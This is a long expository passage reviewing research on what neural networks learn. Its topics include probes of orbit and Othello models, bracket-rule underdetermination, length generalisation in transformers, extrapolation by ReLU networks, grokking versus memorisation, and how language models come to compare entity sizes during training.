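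The corridor of four rooms from the last section can serve as an example. Suppose we fine-tune three imaginary networks four times each, using other histories as the labelled examples, and get these outputs:

| Network | R (room 2) | RLR (room 2) | RR (room 3) | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the room | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracks only the legal moves | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
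| Treats every history separately | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second network can't distinguish rooms 2 and 3, which allow the same moves. Nothing makes the third network treat R and RLR alike, so its outputs for the two agree only by chance. A network has to score well on both measures to show that it extrapolates by room.

### Results for corridors, Othello and orbits

Vafa and colleagues tested real networks on a similar corridor, which they call a lattice, with two to five rooms and an extra move for staying put. They also tested networks trained on 20 million Othello games. The networks' top predictions were always legal in the five-room corridor and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. In the corridor, the probe's scores were high with two or three rooms and fell as the number of rooms grew. These are some of the scores for five rooms and for Othello:

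| Network | Corridor: respecting | Corridor: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The LSTM, which updates a compact summary after every move, did much better than the transformer in the corridor but not in Othello. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states with the same legal moves, like the second network in the example. The trained transformer's distinguishing score was indeed lower for Othello boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for boards with different ones (0.63). But 0.63 is almost the same as the overall score, so this grouping explains little of why the overall score is low.

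The first row of the table is a reason for caution about the Othello scores, because a transformer that had not been trained on any games scored as well as the trained one on respecting the state and better on distinguishing states. But training on games clearly helped with more natural new tasks. The trained transformer judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The trained transformer must have learned something reusable about the board, as we would expect from the interventions on Othello-GPT.

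For orbits, the researchers used a version of the probe with continuous outputs. In each synthetic dataset, the output was a simple linear function of the planet's relative position, its relative velocity and the masses. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. This result agrees with the force experiments and doesn't depend on finding a formula.

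Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the others. They did not tell the models that the numbers they were predicting were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that symbolic regression found F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

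Neither formula includes the distance. Forces differed more than tenfold between the five systems but changed little within most of them, so a model that repeated a typical value for each system could produce such a formula. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three models, so the test measured whether they would recognise it in unlabelled numbers.

### How tokens can hide distances

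In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues blame the failure partly on the 7,000 tokens. Each token starts training as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and searched its token representations for a direction that matched the true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of only about 0.86. When they used it to plot the positions on a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clusters.

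They studied the problem further with small transformers trained on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the learned coordinate followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. In a larger version with 7,000 bins, extra data brought diminishing returns.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network with a poor map of space can't calculate gravity, because it needs distances to do so. This seems too strong. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have represented them precisely in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored nonlinearly, and their measurement of it covered only the token representations, before any layer had processed them. It is more plausible that the network represented distances, but in a form that fine-tuning on a few forces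 could not easily use.

The obvious remedy is to use ordinary numbers for the network's input and output coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When the network's predictions are fed back in as input, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates beat the best token-based ones at every size of training set.

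### Ellipses from a long history, forces from a short one

Even with this remedy, a network that could see 100 past positions did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues suspected that it was fitting an ellipse to the path so far. They trained linear probes to read the forces and the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from networks with different context lengths, meaning the number of past positions a network can see:

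| Context length | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At context lengths in between, the representation shifted steadily from forces to ellipses as the context grew.

We can see why two positions favour forces by writing Newton's law in small time steps. If the star is at the origin and the units make its pull at distance 1 equal to 1, then approximately

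next position = 2 · (current position) − (previous position) − Δt² · **r**/r³

where **r** is the current position, r its distance from the star and Δt the time between steps. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate this bend from the current distance.

With a longer history, the network can use the shape of the orbit. Every point (x, y) on an ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

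r = p − Aₓx − A_y y

Here p sets the size of the ellipse. The vector (Aₓ, A_y) points towards the planet's closest approach to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits. Each past position gives one equation with the same three unknowns. Three exact positions are enough to find them, and the other 97 can average out errors. This may be why networks with longer contexts predicted future positions more accurately.

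The long-context network had therefore learned a compact structure, though not Newton's. If Liu and colleagues had probed it only for forces, they might have concluded that it had no precise model of the orbits. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that world models are not unique, because several theories can work equally well when the only task is to predict planetary motion.

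That is a good reason not to infer from missing forces that a network has only a collection of narrow rules. But it doesn't show that the network of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's theory. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates and modelled one planet orbiting a star whose mass never changed. Because the mass was constant, the two-position network had to learn how force depends on distance, but not how it depends on mass.

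### The limits of linear probes

The probe could have scored highly on forces even if the network never calculated force as a separate step. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives the force as a weighted sum of that position and the two before it. A linear probe can therefore recover an approximate force from any network that keeps its two inputs in linear form and predicts the next position well. However, the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which the weighted sum does not provide, and this is some evidence of a further calculation.

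Probes can also find physical quantities in untrained networks. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, studied DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict video, using video of a swinging pendulum. In six untrained copies, polynomial functions of the activations correlated with the pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that language models' activations correlate more with energy as the models read more of a physical system's trajectory. Without a comparison to an untrained network, such a correlation is weak evidence that the model has learned any physics.

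Bao went further by intervening on a quantity found in three trained networks. The search for it used no energy labels, but the quantity correlated with energy at 0.967 or more and should have stayed constant. It drifted when the networks predicted many steps ahead, and pushing it back towards its starting value reduced their errors by 2.9–3.5%. Holding random quantities constant usually made the errors much larger, although in one network a few of them helped more. Liu and colleagues did no such test, so we don't know whether their networks use the ellipses and forces that the probes found.

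A probe can recover the state perfectly from a model that has the wrong laws of motion. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a model of a pole balanced on a cart. The model represented the current state exactly but added noise when calculating the next state. As the noise increased, the model became worse at controlling the cart, but probes for the state kept an R² of 1.

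### What the failed transfer shows

Vafa and colleagues asked whether what a network learns carries over to new tasks, and their negative result stands for that question. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's theories worked equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas also carried over to others. Their network could predict orbits for a hundred steps, but it could not apply what it had learned to forces after seeing only a few examples. This matters to anyone who hopes to use a predictive network as a starting point for scientific work, whether the network failed because it lacked a law or because it stored distances in an awkward form.

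A network that represents orbits as ellipses might still fail a test based on positions and velocities. For one planet and a star of known mass, Kepler's description contains the same information as Newton's, because the ellipse and the planet's position and direction of travel along it determine its velocity. But a function that is simple in one description can be complicated in the other, and the network might extrapolate in terms of ellipses. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks or fine-tune them to predict forces, so we don't have the experiment that would connect the two papers.

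Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws cover both elliptical orbits and chaotic motion, while fitting ellipses works only for the former. Training a model to predict extra physical quantities can also help. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins per coordinate but trained a transformer to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. The model's forecasts improved, even though it did not use its angular momentum outputs to generate them. They also found that better readings of physical quantities do not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

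## Behaviour on longer inputs and on cases the training data left undecided

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation fit the orbit of a single planet equally well, so data on such orbits cannot determine which of them a network learns. This is called underdetermination: several rules agree on all the training data but disagree elsewhere. A network's behaviour outside the training distribution then depends on its inductive bias, and two networks with perfect scores on familiar inputs may give opposite answers on unfamiliar ones.

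### Two rules for brackets

A string of brackets has equal numbers if it contains as many closing brackets as opening ones. It is properly nested if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as we read from left to right.

| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested |
|---|---|---|
| | yes | yes |
| (( | no | no |
| )( | yes | no |

A network that trains only on strings like the first two could learn either rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on such strings of up to 40 brackets. They varied the number of layers and attention heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same distribution. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening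 and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

The networks' answers formed three clusters. Networks in the first accepted the test strings, as the equal-numbers rule requires, and 66 of them accepted every string. Networks in the second rejected most of the strings, as the nesting rule requires. The third contained 18 networks that accepted strings beginning with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that networks follow one rule or another and rarely something in between. This conclusion fits the first cluster better than the second, since only 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the test strings and only three rejected them all.

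No single-layer network learned nesting. One likely reason is that nesting takes two stages, counting the brackets up to each position and then checking all the positions, whereas checking for equal numbers takes only one count. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards equal numbers but those with two layers towards nesting, so which rule is "simpler" depends on the architecture. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples also changed the score on the test strings, by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

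The networks in the third cluster got at least 99% of the familiar strings right, although judging by the first bracket gives the right answer for only about three quarters of them. They must have used a better method on familiar strings and judged by the first bracket only on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this heuristic is left over from early training, and that the rest of the network learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that would tend to remove leftover weights, and many other single-layer networks seemed to pass through a stage of judging by the first bracket. The researchers did not locate the circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Still, a heuristic that an ordinary test cannot detect can evidently determine a network's answers on unfamiliar inputs.

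### Predicting the rule from a network's internals

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each network's rule from its attention on familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head at the end of the string distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar test strings, and 68% of those that rejected most of the test strings had such a head.

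They then tested predictions on networks they had held back. These scores are the probability that a method ranks a random network from the nesting cluster above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Information used | Familiar training settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
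| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, knowing how a network was built predicted its rule better than inspecting its internals did. Inspection was more useful for new settings, but general statistics that did not measure nesting predicted the rule at least as well as the attention heads did, so the prediction did not depend on understanding the heads.

The heads were not necessarily part of the mechanism either. Forcing attention to be uniform made networks with one type of head worse at nesting, but it made networks with a more common type better. The more common type therefore partly suppressed the rule it predicted. On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing an intervention only on familiar data can miss a component that matters a great deal on other inputs.

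A second experiment used 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. Their training data was consistent with two rules: moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or moving the main clause's auxiliary. One type of attention head again helped predict which rule a network followed, with a score of 0.76, but disabling these heads hardly changed the network's behaviour.

### Which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs

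Length is a common source of underdetermination, because a training set with a maximum length is compatible with any behaviour beyond it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers from scratch on several simple tasks and found that length generalisation varied greatly:

| Task | Result beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | trained to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
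| Copy symbols that are all different | trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | trained to 35, strong at 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | trained to 10, typically about 50% right at 60 |
| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | failed |
| Add numbers; find the parity of a sequence | no better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

They explain the pattern with RASP-L, a small programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute in one pass. A program can compare positions or step to the next one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions or use loops. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on long inputs.

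If all the symbols in a sequence are different, a program can copy a sequence of any length by repeatedly finding the last symbol it copied and writing the one that follows it in the original. If the sequence contains only a's and b's, the last symbol copied occurs in many places, so the program needs that symbol's exact position.

Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture by changing the format of addition. They put matching markers beside digits in the same column, which removed the need for arithmetic on positions. They also had the network write the last digit of the answer first, so that each carry was available when it was needed. With both changes, most networks whose training included sums of more than 40 digits made no errors on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Networks given the markers but the usual order of digits failed on these sums.

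The usual order also worked when long carries were as common as short ones in the training data, so that a rule based on only a few columns no longer fitted the data. These experiments are better evidence than the original pattern of successes, because the researchers used the conjecture to predict which changes would help.

One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also claim only that such programs predict generalisation, not that networks contain them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) goes further by extracting programs from small trained transformers. The method often recovered a short, readable program from networks that generalised to longer inputs, but not from networks that failed to generalise. Its failures are more informative than those of an untested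 method because it worked on similar networks. These results are direct evidence for the program view, though only for small networks and formal tasks.

### From the conjecture to theorems

RASP-L was never fully formal, so *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used C-RASP, a related language whose main operation is counting earlier positions that meet a condition. At every position, a C-RASP program for brackets nested up to four deep subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It accepts the string if the difference stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0.

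Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. For inputs of up to n symbols, this learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols and has almost the lowest possible penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and attention that depends on distance. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs of up to n symbols. Real training uses only a sample of the inputs and doesn't minimise this penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that actual networks will generalise in this way. C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for questions about generalising to longer inputs, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026).

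In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which finite automata C-RASP can express. C-RASP can express the task of checking whether a string is a series of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not the very similar task with the blocks ab and aabb. We can see the difficulty with the second task by counting how often each symbol occurs at each value of the running difference between the number of a's and b's. The valid string aabbaabb and the invalid string abaababb give the same counts.

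The researchers trained transformers on 125 such tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on tasks that C-RASP can express, and fell rapidly on the others. For each task, they selected the settings that worked best on the longest strings and reported the best run, so the successes show that transformers can generalise to longer strings, but not how often they do. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred despite the same selection.

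C-RASP cannot express parity, although a recurrent network generalised on parity from 10 symbols to 10,000. Transformers can overcome this limit by repeating the same layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adjusted the number of repetitions to suit the problem and improved length generalisation on copying, parity and addition.

### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues does not specify how large n must be. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first numerical bounds, for transformers with one or two layers. They argue that a short input can often stand in for a long one. If attention takes a plain average, for example, 600 a's and 400 b's have the same effect as three a's and two b's. If two networks agree on all short inputs, and every long input has a short substitute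 that works for both, the networks must also roughly agree on the long inputs. The required length grows with the size of the weights, the number of different symbols and the desired accuracy.

For C-RASP programs in general, however, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even with only two layers of counting. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this using equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, there is a program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. On strings shorter than the first solution, this program gives the same answers as one that rejects everything. The first solution may be enormously long, or there may be none. If we could calculate a sufficient training length, we could check every string up to it and find out whether the equation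 has a solution, but no algorithm can decide that for all equations.

The result is about the worst case, and real computers use limited precision. For transformers with fixed precision, the researchers proved that training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are always enough and sometimes necessary. A few long examples may therefore help more than many short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) find in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that increasing the training length can be exponentially more efficient than adding examples.

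More training on the same lengths can make a network worse at handling longer inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained with weight decay handled long contexts best after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 steps, with a score 55% higher on a long-context benchmark. Dropout also helped substantially. Weight decay helped networks trained on modular addition replace memorised answers with a general algorithm, but this result gives reason to doubt that smaller weights always favour a rule that works at every length.

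### Why networks continue in straight lines

With numerical inputs, we can see directly how a network behaves where it has no training data. If a network has one input and uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, its graph consists of connected straight segments. Suppose such a network is trained on x² between 0 and 1, fits it closely, and has the correct slope of 2 at x = 1. No training example beyond 1 makes the graph bend again, so it continues in a straight line. At x = 10 the network gives 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, while the right answer is 100.

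Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. The kind of unit determined how they failed outside that range:

| Unit | Behaviour outside the range |
|---|---|
| ReLU | continues along a straight line, giving about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36 |
| GELU, a smooth unit common in transformers | also grows in a straight line, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000 |
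| Sigmoid, which levels off at both ends | flattens out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other |

More data from the same range does not solve this. When Rocha and colleagues increased the training points for a network with twelve ReLU units from 5 to 150, its error within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The network placed its bends better, but its outermost pieces were still straight.

The same kind of network extends |x| almost perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight lines. To extend a function correctly, a network must be able to represent it, and the training data must be sufficient to determine it. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, for instance, but it won't reproduce the other 47 if the training data cover only three.

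The way we present the numbers can determine whether a network continues a function correctly beyond its training range. For positive x, the logarithm of x² is twice the logarithm of x, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. A network that receives and predicts logarithms could therefore continue x² correctly.

Not all networks extrapolate in straight lines. Kang and colleagues, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant answer as the inputs become less familiar. This answer is no better founded than a huge number, though it may look more plausible.

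### Does success require an exact copy of the mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. They claim that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if it uses a representation structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must match those of the mechanism and preserve its relations on every admissible input. The system may find this representation by any method, including gradient descent, and the representation's values may be continuous. But an approximation fitted to the training data doesn't qualify, however accurate it is on that data.

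As stated, the claim is too strong. The addition rule that looks at only six columns is not equivalent to addition, but it would get about 99.95% of random 100-digit sums right. A network that learned this rule from ten-digit sums would generalise very well to numbers ten times as long, failing only on rare carries. Rocha and colleagues would presumably reply that the rule is not exact. That is true, but then the criterion is guaranteed success on every input, not out-of-distribution generalisation as people usually measure it.

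A system can give exact answers without copying the original mechanism. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, follow different steps but give the same result for every list. If we called any two procedures equivalent when they always give the same answers, the criterion would be close to the tautology that a system is right everywhere only if it computes the right function everywhere.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that small errors build up when a system chains many fitted steps together. This depends on what each step does to earlier errors. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.0001. The total after twenty steps is about 105 if each step also doubles the error it receives, but never exceeds 0.0002 if each step halves it. Merged states would let the recurrent parity network remove small differences, which would explain how a fitted, continuous network stayed accurate on such long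 sequences.

It seems reasonable to say that this network meets the criterion, because its states reduce to the two-state parity machine. But then a fitted, continuous network can meet the criterion, and we have to examine what a system has learned to decide whether it does. Rocha and colleagues say that an unthresholded continuous system would refute them if it agreed exactly with the truth, without degrading, on a deliberately difficult change of inputs. This test excludes networks that round their outputs to a symbol, although rounding is one of the main ways an imprecise calculation can produce exactly right answers.

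The criterion is more useful as a warning, since we can sometimes predict a failure from the kinds of function the network can represent.

### How much of insertion sort had to be built in

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (September 2026), Mylonas and Spyropoulos tried to make a network carry out insertion sort reliably. This algorithm takes the numbers in a list one by one and moves each to the left, swapping it with its neighbour until the number before it is no larger. The researchers first examined a standard network designed to learn algorithms, whose training included the correct intermediate steps as well as the sorted lists.

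The network learned to produce the sorted list but largely did not follow the steps of insertion sort. The researchers took the part of the network that reads out the final answer and applied it to the activations at earlier steps, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. It gave the sorted order for half the lists at step 4 and for 52 at step 10. Insertion sort itself finished none of them before step 14.

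Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this a shortcut, but it need not be a bad rule. The network can compare each number with all the others, so it could find a number's place by counting how many are smaller. That would be a correct sorting algorithm with far fewer sequential steps than insertion sort. The study did not determine what the network computed, so it shows only that the network did not follow insertion sort.

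The researchers then built a network that had little choice but to follow it. They supplied:

- a chain of positions in which values could move only to a neighbouring position
- the result of every comparison between neighbours, so the network did not have to learn which of two numbers is larger
- six predefined roles for positions, such as "the number now being inserted", with each position forced back into one of them after every step
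- a separate mechanism for swapping values
- the correct roles and values at every step of training
- an extra unit that collected information from the whole chain, with its own training signal for whether the current insertion had finished

The network still had to learn mostly how the roles should change and when to swap, given the current roles and the results of the comparisons. After training only on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers correctly. When the researchers removed only the training signal for the extra unit, the network sorted none of the lists correctly, even at length 16. The unit still had access to all the information it needed, but the network did not learn to use it.

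They did not remove the other aids one at a time, so we don't know whether the network needed them all. The transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained to sort had none of these aids and still handled lists somewhat longer than those in training. Those transformers could learn any method that sorted the lists, whereas the network with the aids had to reproduce a particular method step by step.

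## Whether larger models and more data produce more algorithmic behaviour

Mylonas and Spyropoulos got a network to sort long lists reliably by building much of the procedure into it. Developers of language models mostly train general-purpose networks instead, and give them more parameters and more data. Furman expects this growth to favour short programs, whereas on the heuristics view larger networks will mainly collect more rules.

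### The cost of a table and the room to store one

The argument that scale favours algorithms starts from the fact that the more cases the training data cover, the less storage a rule needs compared with a lookup table. A table of all sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or 87,000 bits in total. Modulo 1,009, the table has about a million entries of ten bits each, or 10 million bits. The range of numbers is nine times as large, but the table is more than a hundred times as large. A network that uses the trigonometric method has to store the position of every number on its circles, so that storage also grows about ninefold, but the method itself stays the same.

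On the other hand, a larger model has more room to memorise. If each parameter stores 0.8 bits, 13 million parameters could hold the whole table modulo 1,009, and many language models have billions of parameters.

Two studies of compression suggest that larger language models do not use their extra capacity only to memorise training examples. *Requential Coding* (2026) compares models of different sizes that each read the same two billion tokens once. The larger models reached a lower training loss without retaining disproportionately more information from the text, and a generalisation guarantee based on their compressed size became tighter as they grew. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The information stored per parameter appears to fall as these models grow, so the gap between training and test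 loss shrinks. But such guarantees cover only new text from the training distribution, and a model that learned many heuristics with shared parts, rather than a general algorithm, might also compress well.

### A race between memorising and generalising

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye found that many networks large enough to memorise their training set generalised immediately instead of grokking.

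One study trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime, using a range of primes. The generalisation time was the number of passes through the data before a network got 99% of the withheld pairs right. The memorisation time was the number of passes before a network of the same size fitted an equal amount of random labels. The smallest networks learned nothing useful. Somewhat larger ones generalised faster than they could memorise, so they showed no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In still larger ones memorisation was faster, and they grokked.

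The memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of a network's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1f) passes

A network takes about 37 passes to memorise data that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 1,000 passes to memorise data that fill four tenths. Larger networks also generalised faster, but memorisation time fell more steeply with size than generalisation time did. Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began, although grokking typically began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted.

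In these experiments, extra room to memorise led networks to memorise first, but the large networks still learned the rule eventually. More data had the opposite effect. A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise, and Song and Ye extrapolated that above a prime of about 168 no network of any size would consistently memorise first. This was roughly right. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked in all ten runs, but they found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191.

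One of their results weakens the argument that learning a rule takes fewer parameters than memorising examples. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that learned division had only slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to memorise the training half of the table (about 55,000 for 113). A rule that is short on paper may therefore still take many parameters for a network to learn. The saving in parameters should be clearer for larger tables.

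Transformers can also either memorise or use a general method when they have to work out a new function from examples in their input. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers that read some points from an unknown linear function and predict its value at the next point. A network trained on few functions can store them all and identify which one it has been given. Once the training set contained enough different functions (fewer than 32,768), the networks switched to something close to ridge regression, a standard method for estimating a function from data, and could then handle functions that were not in the training set.

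The switch may depend on how quickly the networks learn each solution, even if they still have room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer on a related task and argue that its memorising and generalising parts develop largely independently. The outcome depends on how quickly each part learns, and memorisation slows down as the number of tasks grows. The general solution may also be temporary. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on enough functions to generalise kept moving closer to the memorising solution during long training, apparently faster than they approached the general one.

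### Which country is larger?

The most direct evidence on scale in language models comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked how models' answers to questions such as "Which is larger, France or Brazil?" changed during training. France appears 211.5 million times in the training text and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the name that appears more often will choose France. A model that always picks the first name in the question will also choose France. Of these three models, only the one that compares the areas will choose Brazil.

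At many points in training, the researchers fitted a simple regression to predict the model's choices from three things: how much more often one name had appeared so far, the order of the names in the question, and the ratio of the true values. They removed each in turn. If removing the ratio made the regression much less accurate, the model's answers must have followed the true values. They asked every question in both orders so they could distinguish a preference for the first or last name from a preference for a particular country.

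They applied this method to OLMo-2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. In all four sizes, the answers first followed frequency and then position. Only the two larger models went on to follow the true areas:

| Parameters | Training tokens before answers followed the areas | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | not within 4 trillion | 60.9% |
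| 7 billion | not within 3.9 trillion | 64.7% |
| 13 billion | about 1 trillion | 74.4% |
| 32 billion | about 400 billion | 84.5% |

Accuracy alone would not have shown this sequence. The smallest model was right 66.7% of the time after 5 billion tokens and 44.3% after 693 billion. Large countries tend to appear more often in text, so the early preference for familiar names helped, and the model presumably lost that advantage when it began choosing by position.

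The order of the phases was fairly consistent across nine kinds of comparison, including people's birth years and films' box-office takings. Chan and colleagues also reversed each question, for instance by asking which country is smaller. In the earliest saved version of the 32-billion model, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of the 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine reversed ones, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. Even the 32-billion model failed to learn some of the comparisons.

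To find out what causes the phases, the researchers trained networks of 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated the answers to such comparisons. When these sentences made up none of the tokens or only 0.01%, the networks never got past the preference for a position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they skipped the position phase and learned the task within the first 1,000 steps. Selecting text in which all countries appeared about equally often weakened the frequency phase and made the networks learn the correct comparison sooner.

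In one run, the added sentences left out 20% of the country pairs, but the answers on those pairs came to follow the true areas about as closely as the answers on the other pairs. So the networks had not just stored the answer for each pair. A network could generalise to the omitted pairs by learning a size for each country and comparing the two, which is the intended rule.

But nobody has yet found that rule inside the models. Chan and colleagues call the last phase "the correct algorithm" on the basis of a regression on a model's answers, which cannot show how the model produces them. By the end of training, the largest model gave the right answer in both orders for 78.1% of country pairs and the wrong answer in both orders for 9.1%. For the rest, its answer changed with the order, so the position heuristic had not quite disappeared. The small networks also remained more accurate when the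 right answer was the more familiar name. Sasaki and colleagues, who found that models used crude cues to make comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m, also accept that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

Small and large models may also differ because small ones fail to use information they have learned. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare quantities such as the lengths of rivers, and also to state those quantities. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numerical knowledge when it was more reliable, but models with 7 or 8 billion did not. Superficial cues predicted the smaller models' choices better than their own numbers did. Larger models therefore did better even when a smaller one had more accurate numbers.

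### Simple statistics and the probability of a word

One study seems to contradict the idea that bigger models move beyond heuristics. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 saved versions of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the log probability each model gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in the training text, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Together, these quantities explained up to 98% of the variation.

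That figure is a peak from early in training, when the models mostly reproduced how common each word is. Every model peaked between 86% and 98%. The share then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, though never below half. During the same period, the largest models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests. They also depended less on word frequency and more on longer sequences of words.

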